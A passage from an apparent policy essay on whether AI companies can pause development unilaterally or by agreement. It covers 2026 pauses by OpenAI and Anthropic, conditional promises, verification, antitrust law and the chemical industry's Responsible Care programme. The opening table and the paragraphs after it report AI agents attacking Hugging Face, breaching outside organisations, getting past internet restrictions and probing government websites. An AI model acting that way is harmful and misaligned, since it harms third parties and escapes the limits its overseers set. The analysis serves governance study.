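At the time of that change, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were suggesting that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, Semafor also reported. Within six months, Anthropic and OpenAI had each stopped some of their work without such help.

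| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Training its latest models for release by trial and reward | Two weeks | Its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Its models breached outside organisations during tests |
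| September | OpenAI | Most other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | No end date given | Its agents got past restrictions |
| September | OpenAI | Release of its newest model | No new date given | The model failed internal safety tests |
| November | Anthropic | Training its next model | At least six weeks | No single accident |

OpenAI described its August pause in a September post, *Path to Astra*, and said its largest planned training run of this kind had stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced its own pause in a post on 31 August. Accounts differ on what led to OpenAI's wider halt in September. Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that got past internet restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

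These pauses weaken the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop alone. They provide little evidence about agreements, because there is no public sign that either company stopped on condition that the other did. Anthropic's policy did not require its August pause either. Since April the policy had stated that Anthropic might pause in cases its rules did not cover, and the company did so in August.

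The August and September pauses may have been in the companies' commercial interest. After its agents attacked another company, OpenAI risked lawsuits, investigations and further accidents if it carried on as before. Two weeks is also too short for a rival to gain much. Each company set the terms of its own pause, so it could decide when its safeguards were good enough to start again. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of restraint, since no accident forced it, but six weeks is much less than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain.

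### "We stop if you stop"

A conditional promise is meant to remove the fear of stopping alone. A company promises to pause if its rivals do, so it loses nothing if they refuse. But if every company makes the same promise, each can wait for the others, and all can carry on without breaking their word. They need a way to start together, such as an agreed date or an outsider who collects the promises and announces when enough companies have joined.

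The number of parties that must join before an agreement takes effect also matters. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, takes effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it. Some never have, so the treaty is still not in force.

Anthropic set out three conditional promises in the February policy, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, keeps them:

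- **Anthropic leads.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their precautions, and delay its own model until it does.
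- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it won't necessarily delay a model.

"Highly capable" is a high bar. In the July version, a model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI probably causes the field to advance twice as fast. None of the three promises requires a delay if Anthropic is level with its rivals and just one of them is careless. This is likely because the second promise depends on every competitor. Suppose, for illustration, that each competitor independently has an 80% chance of being able to show it is careful. The chance that all of them can is 51% with three competitors and 33% with five.

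Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies and will have to use its judgement. A rival that wants Anthropic to slow down therefore has to be careful and let Anthropic see that it is.

Verification also determines whether a company gains by cheating. Suppose two companies agree to pause for 26 weeks. Each earns 10 a week while both keep the agreement and 4 a week once both are racing again. A company that secretly carries on earns 20 a week until its rival finds out, after which both race. If both keep to the pause throughout, each earns 260. A company that cheats from the start earns 248 if its rival finds out after nine weeks, which is less than it would earn by keeping the agreement. If discovery takes ten weeks, it earns 264 and the pause is likely to fail.

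When only five weeks of a pause remain, a company that expects to stay undetected for nine weeks can cheat without penalty. Ending a pause when companies pass a safety test is therefore safer than ending it on a fixed date.

An inspector would have to confirm that the company had stopped the work it promised to stop, had not moved it to another site or a partner, and had met the conditions for starting again. Outsiders can't tell whether the work has stopped by watching a data centre, so the inspector would need the company's internal records. In its February policy, Anthropic promised that if its models reached the research threshold, it would keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems. An embedded evaluator with access to such logs at two companies could tell each whether the other had stopped.

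### Coordinated pausing as a worked scheme

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out how companies could pause together in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a GovAI paper. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work.
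4. Researchers analyse the capability and put adequate precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had behaved dangerously. It paused some training on its own, added safeguards and started again. No competitor is known to have paused in response to OpenAI's news. Anthropic stopped some similar work in the same month, but breaches by its own models had given it a reason to do so.

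Companies would also give up the most at the third step. A company would have to stop because a competitor's model failed a test, even if its own had passed. It might suspect the competitor of exaggerating the danger to gain time. The competitor would have to reveal a capability that its rivals might want to copy.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes companies pause, and conclude that antitrust law is a particular obstacle. The legal risk varies between the versions:

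| Version | Why a company would pause | Legal weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pauses | Public pressure | Little risk if each company decides alone, but nobody can enforce a pause |
| Agreement between developers | A promise to each other | Resembles rivals agreeing to limit output |
| One auditor for several developers | A promise tied to the auditor's tests | A court may treat separate contracts with the auditor as one agreement between rivals |
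| Legal requirement | A duty under the law | Little antitrust risk, but a legislature must act first |

A shared auditor solves much of the verification problem but not the legal one. US courts can find a conspiracy between companies that never met if each accepted the same terms from a common partner on the understanding that the others would too. A company could reduce this risk by promising to follow the auditor's findings about its own models whatever its rivals did, but that would remove the assurance that the others would pause too, which is the purpose of the scheme.

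### The chemical industry's experiment

No AI agreement has lasted long enough for a statistical study of whether its members behaved better than other companies, but such a study exists for an agreement in the chemical industry. In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and confidence in chemical companies fell throughout the decade. In October 1989 their US trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

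*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the program's rules. Six codes set out over 100 management practices for companies to follow, on subjects such as emergency planning and pollution prevention, but did not limit pollution itself. Each company assessed itself every year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel companies but had never done so for failing to meet the requirements, and a member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

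To test the programme, King and Lenox used the reports on toxic emissions that US law requires from factories. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit. They scored each company by how far its facilities were above or below that level, and measured its improvement by the yearly change in that score.

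Companies that polluted more than others in their branch were more likely to be members, as were larger and better-known companies. Members improved more slowly than non-members, but the programme had no significant effect when King and Lenox instead controlled for lasting differences between companies. The second test is weaker because few companies joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about whether the programme made members worse, but more confident that members improved no faster than non-members. Toxic emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so members could point to real progress that did not depend on the programme.

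They favour opportunism as the explanation. A company could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and do little of the work, since nobody checked. Membership could even protect a heavy polluter by making it look like everyone else. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) distinguishes this from free riding by companies that stay outside. Nash, who has studied such codes, notes that a company can get many of a trade association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining. Strict enforcement would reduce shirking by members but give more companies a reason to stay out.

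Other explanations are possible. Members may have reported their emissions more fully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier. Members may also have made the easy improvements before 1990. King and Lenox add that their models explain little of the variation between companies and that they studied only one programme.

Later research both supports and qualifies the finding. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reported in 2013 that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. In a companion study of the same industry, they found that the programme cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two thirds. The difference makes sense because an explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while neighbours suffer much of the harm from routine pollution. Similarly, most pauses by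 AI companies so far have followed their own accidents.

Responsible Care also changed. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie, who defended the programme for the industry, said it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with "third-party verification". King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme improve. He concluded that effective programmes tend to have impartial compliance checks, somewhere to negotiate new rules, and pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

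The comparison with AI has limits. The FMF has six members, so each can notice more easily if another does nothing, and the largest developers may gain enough from a safer industry to act even if others do not. The FMF's members also scored well in Wang and colleagues' study, whereas heavy polluters were more likely to join Responsible Care. But AI developers compete to release new models quickly, and a promise to slow down would cost them more than a promise to hold meetings about emissions.

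The two studies measured different things, however. Wang's team scored what companies had published about their practices. A chemical company that adopted the codes and published its annual self-assessment might have scored well by that method while its emissions stayed high. King and Lenox could compare emissions because the law required every large factory to report the same chemicals in the same units. The nearest equivalent for AI may be the reports of critical safety incidents that California now requires from large developers. They would allow a similar study only if companies counted incidents in the same way and the state published enough detail to compare one company with another.
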